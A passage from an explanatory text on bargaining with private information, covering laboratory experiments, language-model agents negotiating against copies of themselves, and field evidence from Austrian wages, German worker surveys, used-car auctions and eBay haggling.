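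As in the hiring example, breakdowns have to be more common when the gain is small, to keep people honest. Comparing each sum with the next larger one, Camerer and colleagues show that breakdowns at the smaller sum can be part of an incentive-efficient rule if

smaller sum / larger sum < chance of at least the larger sum / chance of at least the smaller sum

At 2 dollars, the ratio of the gains (2/3) is below the chance of the larger gain (4/5), so some breakdowns are worth having. At 4 dollars, the ratio (4/5) is above the chance (2/3), so breakdowns are not worth having. In the hiring example, the ratio is 40/80 and the chance is 3/4, which is why turning away some high types can be incentive efficient.

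The condition doesn't determine exact terms, so Camerer and colleagues worked out two cases. In the first, the pair always splits the sum equally. A subject with 6 dollars then keeps 3 but could keep 3.50 by claiming to have 5, so a claim of 5 has to fail one time in seven to remove the gain from lying. In the second, breakdowns occur only at sums where they are worthwhile, so the uninformed subject must get 2 dollars whenever the sum is 4 or more.

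| Sum | Deals if the split is always equal | Deals if all avoidable breakdowns are avoided | Deals observed | Uninformed subject's average payment in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the sum grew, as any honest rule requires. This is a notable success for the theory, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the subjects bargain. Payments were a mixture of the two cases. When the sum was 4 dollars or less, about half of deals were equal splits. When it was 5 or 6 dollars, the most common payment was 2 dollars, and about a fifth of deals were equal splits.

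Bargaining broke down often enough to discourage subjects with the largest sum from hiding it. A subject with 6 dollars averaged about 3.13 dollars per round, and would have averaged 2.97 with the deals typical of subjects with 5 dollars and 2.26 with those typical of subjects with 1 dollar. But subjects with 3 dollars averaged 0.84 and could have made about 1.00 by bargaining as if they had 1 dollar. Some people with medium sums were thus more generous than self-interest required.

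The theory can't explain why pairs with 6 dollars failed to agree in 19% of rounds, when both predictions are zero. Practice hardly helped, since the overall deal rate was only about three percentage points higher in the second half of the experiment. Some pairs may have failed to agree because they ran out of time. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds, and an agreement counted only if the two positions matched for a second and a half.

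A deal was also about five percentage points less likely for each extra dollar the uninformed subject demanded at the start. A statistical model that used only the bargaining positions and their timing predicted breakdowns about as well as one that used the sum itself, and a model with both did better than either. These correlations don't show what would happen if someone were made to open with a lower demand, because stubborn people may both ask for more and refuse more often.

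### When the total gain is known

Bochet and colleagues tested Jackson and colleagues' prediction that bargainers reach efficient deals if they know the total gain and can price bundles. Each buyer and seller bargained over three items, and about half of all the items were worth trading. Subjects could make, accept and refuse offers in any order. In some versions, they knew only their own values. In others, they also knew the total gain, or knew both sides' values. In each version, some pairs could price bundles and others could only price each item separately.

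For example, suppose a buyer values each of three items at 50, and the seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40. The total possible gain is 20, from trading the two cheaper items. A buyer who knows this total and can make one final set of offers asks for a gain of 20 on any purchase, offering 30 for one item, 80 for a pair and 130 for all three. The seller breaks even by selling the two cheaper items and would lose money on any other sale. If costs could be anywhere from 0 to 100, a buyer who doesn't know the total would offer 67 for a pair, and the seller would refuse.

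When pairs could bundle items, those who knew only the total gain agreed about as often as those who knew everything, and more often than those who knew only their own values. Knowing the total did not have this effect when pairs couldn't bundle. Both findings match the theory, but pairs who could bundle also made tougher demands for bundles than for single items, which the theory doesn't predict.

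More information did not lead to larger gains overall. It helped when the gain was small, because that is when private information is most likely to prevent a deal. When the gain was large, better-informed subjects took more risks and disagreed about what was fair, so they failed to reach a deal more often. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

Bochet and colleagues varied what subjects knew and kept the rest of the setting the same, so they could separate breakdowns caused by private information from those with other causes. Some bargaining still failed when subjects knew everything, and these failures were correlated with the attitudes to risk and fairness that subjects had shown elsewhere in the experiment. The correlation is across subjects, and no version of the experiment changed their attitudes directly, so it may not be causal. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that revealing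 outside options would by itself end breakdowns.

Most pairs also took turns making offers, though they didn't have to, and those that did were more likely to reach an efficient deal. When people conceded, they often moved halfway towards the other side's latest demand. The alternating offers in Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's models therefore describe reasonably well how people bargain when left to themselves, at least in a laboratory.

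### Language-model agents

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, repeated the experiment on information with ten AI language models, each bargaining against a copy of itself. The seller had a cost and the buyer had a value, both between 20 and 100. Each agent knew its own number, which is the price at which it would be no better off than without a deal, and was told either nothing more, whether a profitable price existed, or the other side's exact number. Erdogan and colleagues chose 15 pairs of numbers for which a deal was worthwhile, and scored each outcome by the Nash product, from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. Telling agents the exact numbers, rather than only that a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the agents could exchange six messages. The same information lowered Grok 4.7's average by 0.54, to 0.17, and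 GPT-5.1's by 0.20, to 0.57. If every negotiation had ended in a deal, a score of 0.17 would correspond to a split of about 96 to 4.

The uneven splits are closer to self-interested play than the even ones. The last message could only accept or refuse, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer, and with full information it could demand nearly the whole gain. GPT-6 Sol's more even deals resemble those of people who care about fairness. We can't tell from the experiment why the models differ. It also doesn't test the one-sided case, because both sides had private information at the outset. The agents bargained against copies of themselves, so we learn little about how they would deal with a different model or a person.

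## Evidence from wages, used cars and online haggling

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study real negotiations usually can't observe the outside options. They can instead look for a law that changes the options, ask people what they think their options are, or infer the options from the offers people accept and refuse.

### Unemployment benefit and wages

One alternative to any job is not working, and the government sets part of its value through unemployment benefit. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four reforms of this benefit in Austria, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised the benefit for workers in certain pay brackets, by as much as 28% in 1985, and left it unchanged for others. They used social security records to compare wage growth in the two groups. Austria suits this test because workers who quit can claim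 the benefit after 28 days, so it is part of what they would get by leaving.

Jäger and colleagues tested a version of the Nash solution in which the wage is a weighted average of what the worker produces and the value of not working. The weight on the worker's output, φ, measures the worker's bargaining power. The even splits in the hiring example correspond to φ = 1/2. They set φ at 0.1, because studies of firms that become more productive find that workers get about 10 cents of each extra dollar.

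Austrian workers who leave a job spend an average of about 10.4% of the following years on benefit. An extra dollar of benefit therefore adds 10.4 cents directly to the value of leaving. It also raises the pay the worker can expect in later jobs, because the next employer will bargain in the same way. If s is the rise in the wage for each extra dollar of benefit, then

s = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896s)

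which gives s = 0.48. Allowing for time out of work without benefit reduces the prediction to 0.24.

The actual response was less than 1 cent per dollar. Jäger and colleagues could rule out a response above 3 cents in their preferred analysis and above 7 cents in every other version. Most of the predicted 48 cents depends on how future employers will bargain, but the direct effect alone would be 9 cents, which is still too large. If only φ can vary, even a 3-cent response would require workers to get 77 cents of each extra dollar they produce.

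Slow wage adjustment doesn't seem to explain the result. Wages had not responded after two years, and the pay of new hires, which firms can set afresh, did not respond either. The wages of workers who were likely to spend a long time on benefits if they left also did not respond. Collective agreements cover about 95% of Austrian workers, but they set minimum wages, and manufacturing firms paid over 20% more than the minimum on average.

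### Why the benefit might not matter

The outside option principle offers a simple explanation. The benefit was worth 41% of previous pay at the start of the period and 55% of take-home pay by 2001. Most workers would be worse off if they quit to claim it, so their threat to quit isn't credible, and a somewhat higher benefit doesn't change that. Jäger and colleagues consider a bargaining model of this kind, by Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom, a promising explanation for their findings.

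The principle fits less well for people hired out of unemployment. They can collect the benefit while they negotiate, so it belongs in their disagreement payoff even on Binmore and colleagues' account, and a higher benefit should raise their starting pay. But their pay did not respond either. Some of them may not have bargained, since surveys of American workers and German employers suggest that firms set pay by a fixed offer about as often as by negotiation. However, models of fixed offers can also predict a large response to benefits.

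Van Damme and Lang's theorem suggests a second explanation, that an efficient deal has to ignore an outside option that only the worker knows. This fits the Austrian reforms poorly, because the benefit depends on past pay according to a fixed schedule, so an employer could work it out. Under the theorem, a worker with a better private option can't get more than other workers. When everyone's options improve publicly, though, the theorem allows wages to stay the same but doesn't predict that they will. If both outside options in the hiring example rise by 4, the averaged formula raises the flat wage from 65 to 67, but leaving it at 65 would be just as efficient, since both types would still accept.

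### Workers who misjudge their options

A third explanation is that workers don't know what they could get elsewhere. Nearly all the theories in earlier sections assume that the informed side knows its own outside option. Jäger, Roth and colleagues tested this in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, using a 2019 survey in Germany. They asked employees to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. The employees then estimated whether the new job would pay more, less or the same, and by how much.

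The researchers could link 558 respondents to employment records. To estimate what each could earn elsewhere, they looked at former coworkers who had left the same firm, claimed unemployment benefit and then found another job. Such moves are probably involuntary, because workers in Germany who quit have to wait 12 weeks for the benefit. Coworkers are an imperfect stand-in for the respondent, but a good one on average, since when respondents had changed jobs in the past, their pay had changed about as much as that of coworkers who left before them.

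When people who left one firm typically did 10% better than people who left another, workers at the first firm expected to do only about 1% better if they left. The median worker expected the same pay elsewhere as in their current job. Respondents also tended to think their pay was typical. About half placed themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles of pay in their occupation, a range that contains only a fifth of workers.

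Workers at low-paying firms underestimated their outside options, by about 10 percentage points at firms around the 24th percentile of pay. Going by the survey's average, a worker who earns 50 but could earn 60 elsewhere would expect only about 51. Such a worker has little reason to look for another job or to mention one in a negotiation, so the firm can keep paying 50. An employer that hires regularly may even know more about the worker's alternatives than the worker does, which reverses the usual assumption about who has private information.

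In an online experiment with 2,468 German employees, Jäger and colleagues showed about half of them the average pay of similar workers. Those who had underestimated that average by 10 points raised their estimate of their own outside option by 4.9 points. A 10-point rise in that estimate increased the stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points, from an average of 23%, and the stated chance of asking for a raise by 4 points. People reported these intentions a few minutes after seeing the information, and the experiment doesn't show whether they later asked for a raise or whether their employers agreed.

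Misjudgment better explains why wages respond weakly to jobs elsewhere than why they did not respond to the Austrian benefit. In a separate survey, Austrian employees knew their own benefit levels, so they should have noticed the direct 9 cents. Their mistakes might have delayed the other 39 cents, which depend on what later employers would pay.

### Used-car auctions

Wage records don't contain the offers that people refused. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) uses records that do, covering about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were either other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Each seller set a secret reserve price before the auction. If the highest bid fell short of it, the bidder could bargain with the seller, usually by phone. The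 bid served as the first offer, and the two sides took turns to accept, quit or make a counteroffer.

Both sides have private information here, so the relevant theorem is Myerson and Satterthwaite's. To measure waste, Larsen had to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers and sellers who never revealed it. Buyers' values are easier to estimate. A bidder in an auction with rising prices should stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so the prices at which auctions end indicate how buyers' values vary.

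Larsen estimated sellers' values from their replies to the first offer. A seller who accepts 6,000 dollars must value the car at no more than that, and one who ends the talks must value it at no less. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value it at more or less than 6,000 dollars. Suppose 100 sellers receive this offer, and 56 accept, 20 end the talks and 24 make a counteroffer. Then between 56 and 80 of them value the car at 6,000 dollars or less. Larsen estimated this same range, 56% to 80%, for first offers about 1,000 dollars below the price predicted from the car's characteristics. The method assumes that sellers don't make obvious mistakes and that, for similar cars, the size of the bid is unrelated to the seller's value, but it doesn't assume any particular equilibrium.

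By the revelation principle, Larsen also didn't need to know the parties' strategies. He only had to estimate which combinations of values led to a deal. He could then compare the actual talks with other mechanisms, including the one with the largest total gain among those in which people report honestly and take part willingly. The results for cars offered by dealers are below, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty about sellers' values.

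| Procedure | Average gain per negotiation | Talks that end in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| A deal whenever there is a gain | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Best honest mechanism | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Final offer by the seller | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Final offer by the buyer | $1,776–4,332 | 27–61% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

About 35% of the actual talks failed. In roughly half to two thirds of these failures, the car was worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Assuming full information would have meant treating every failed talk as one with no possible gain. The parties lost 17–23% of the possible gains overall, and 12–20% when the seller was a large institution.

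Private information alone doesn't force buyers and sellers to lose this much. The best honest mechanism would lose at most 59 dollars per negotiation, or under 3% of the possible gain. In the textbook case, where the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it loses 16%. It loses less at these auctions because the buyer values the car more than the seller does in over four fifths of negotiations, and the deals it misses are worth little. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, but it explains only a small part of the loss.

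Larsen suggests several reasons for the rest. The parties may have settled into a wasteful equilibrium, or taking turns may itself be wasteful. The best mechanism may also be impractical, because everyone would need to know how values are distributed and understand why honesty is in their interest. Larsen points out that many of these obstacles might also disappear if both sides knew each other's values, so they are not as separate from private information as they look in the numbers.

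A final offer by the seller would do almost as well as the best mechanism, while a final offer by the buyer could cut the share of talks that succeed to as little as 27%. Sellers' values vary much more than buyers', so a buyer who has to name a single price is more likely than a seller to misjudge it. The buyer could also offer less than the auction price, which almost never happens in the actual talks. If the seller made the final offer, the buyer's average gain would fall from about 830 dollars to between 474 and 649.

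Waste of a similar size occurs when only one side has private information. Larsen cites a study of ransom negotiations for Spaniards captured by North African pirates, in which Attila Ambrus, Eric Chaney and Igor Salitsky estimated a loss of 14%.

Larsen and Zhang (2021) found another way to estimate a seller's value, from the seller's choice of secret reserve price. A higher reserve price makes a sale less likely but raises the price if the car sells. Suppose a slightly higher reserve price would lower the chance of a sale by 5 percentage points and the seller's average revenue, counting failed sales as zero, by 300 dollars. A seller who is indifferent between the two reserve prices must value the car at 300/0.05, or 6,000 dollars.

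Larsen and Zhang then measured a party's bargaining power as the fraction it gets of what it would earn by making a final offer. In the hiring example, Myerson's neutral solution gives the firm and each type of worker a bargaining power of exactly one half. Buyers and sellers at the auctions had similar bargaining power on average, but sellers had much more when they were manufacturers or when many buyers competed for the car.

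### Haggling on eBay

Car dealers negotiate for a living, and the winner of an auction has already outbid other buyers. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied less experienced people in 12,012 eBay negotiations between 2012 and 2013. They bargained over 36 products, such as phones and game consoles, nearly all of them used. The seller listed a price, the buyer made a lower offer, and the two could then exchange a few more offers. They reached a deal 30% of the time.

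Without an auction, Freyberger and Larsen had to infer both sides' values from the offers. The lowest price a seller asks for or accepts is an upper limit on the item's value to the seller, and a price at which the seller ends the talks is a lower limit. The highest price a buyer offers or accepts is a lower limit on its value to the buyer. These limits are too loose to measure waste, because they are consistent with every failed negotiation having offered a gain and with none having done so.

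Freyberger and Larsen therefore added assumptions and tested them. If an assumption leads to a lower limit above the upper limit, it must be false, apart from estimation error. One assumption, that a seller who lists a higher price never values the item less than a seller who lists a lower one, led to contradictions for all 36 products. One reason could be details that both parties can see but that are missing from the data, such as a cracked screen. Freyberger and Larsen kept weaker assumptions, for example that sellers who list higher prices tend to value the item more.

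Some sellers secretly tell eBay to accept any offer above one price and to refuse any offer below another. Freyberger and Larsen checked their estimated limits on sellers' values against these instructions, which they had not used to make the estimates, and the two were consistent.

For one popular phone on eBay, buyers and sellers made a deal in 27.6% of negotiations, although a deal would have been worthwhile in at least 50.8%, so at least 46% of worthwhile deals failed. For the median product, at least 37% failed, and this lower bound ranged from 18% to 54% across products. When dealers were selling cars, 21–26% of worthwhile deals failed. Amateurs on eBay thus seem to miss more worthwhile deals than professionals do, but the two groups also differ in what they trade and how they meet.

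The estimated minimum share of worthwhile deals that failed was lower for new products and for sellers who had eBay accept or refuse offers automatically. It was higher when the buyer had more experience or the seller had more reviews. A lower minimum doesn't prove that fewer worthwhile deals failed, because the true share could be anywhere above it. Freyberger and Larsen compared the talks with an ideal in which every worthwhile deal happens, not with the best honest mechanism, so we can't tell from their estimates how much of the waste on eBay is unavoidable.

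### What field data cannot separate

Offers reveal how much a buyer is willing to pay, but not how much of that depends on the buyer's alternatives. A buyer who values a phone at 200 dollars but could gain 50 by shopping elsewhere will pay up to 150, as will a buyer who values it at 150 and has no alternative. Freyberger and Larsen note that their method can't distinguish these two buyers and doesn't need to, since both would gain the same from a deal.

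The difference is crucial for the theory of repeated offers because the Coase conjecture applies to a buyer with nowhere else to go, while Board and Pycia's result applies to one who can shop elsewhere. When an eBay negotiation fails, the offers alone don't show which theory applies. Freyberger and Larsen also excluded negotiations in which either party was bargaining with someone else on the site at the same time, because that party's willingness to trade might then change during the talks. This removed 54% of the original negotiations, including those in which an alternative was most visible.

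The same difficulty limits what Larsen's estimates imply for policy. A seller who fails to sell a car can bring it back to another auction, and the car's value to the seller includes that chance. If auction houses permanently adopted a better procedure, future sales would become more attractive and sellers might hold out for more today. Larsen's figures therefore apply to improving one negotiation while everything else stays the same. Daniel Keniston's study of autorickshaw fares in India modeled the parties' alternatives, but estimated them by assuming that the market was in a stable equilibrium, not by observing them.

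Researchers studying wages can observe some of a worker's alternatives, but not the private ones. They can calculate a worker's unemployment benefit, but so can the employer. They can also measure the average pay of former coworkers, but this may differ from the offer a particular worker has. Pay records look the same whether a firm gave a raise to match a competitor's offer or to reward better work.

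The three explanations for weak wage responses also differ most when a worker's outside offer is private. Suppose a worker who earns 65 gets an offer of 80 elsewhere. Under the outside option principle, a firm that knows about the offer matches it. If the firm can't verify the offer and never lets a worthwhile deal fail, it pays this worker no more than a colleague who falsely claims to have one. If workers misjudge their options, many will never look for the offer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what offers the worker had or could have had, what the worker believed, and what the firm could check.
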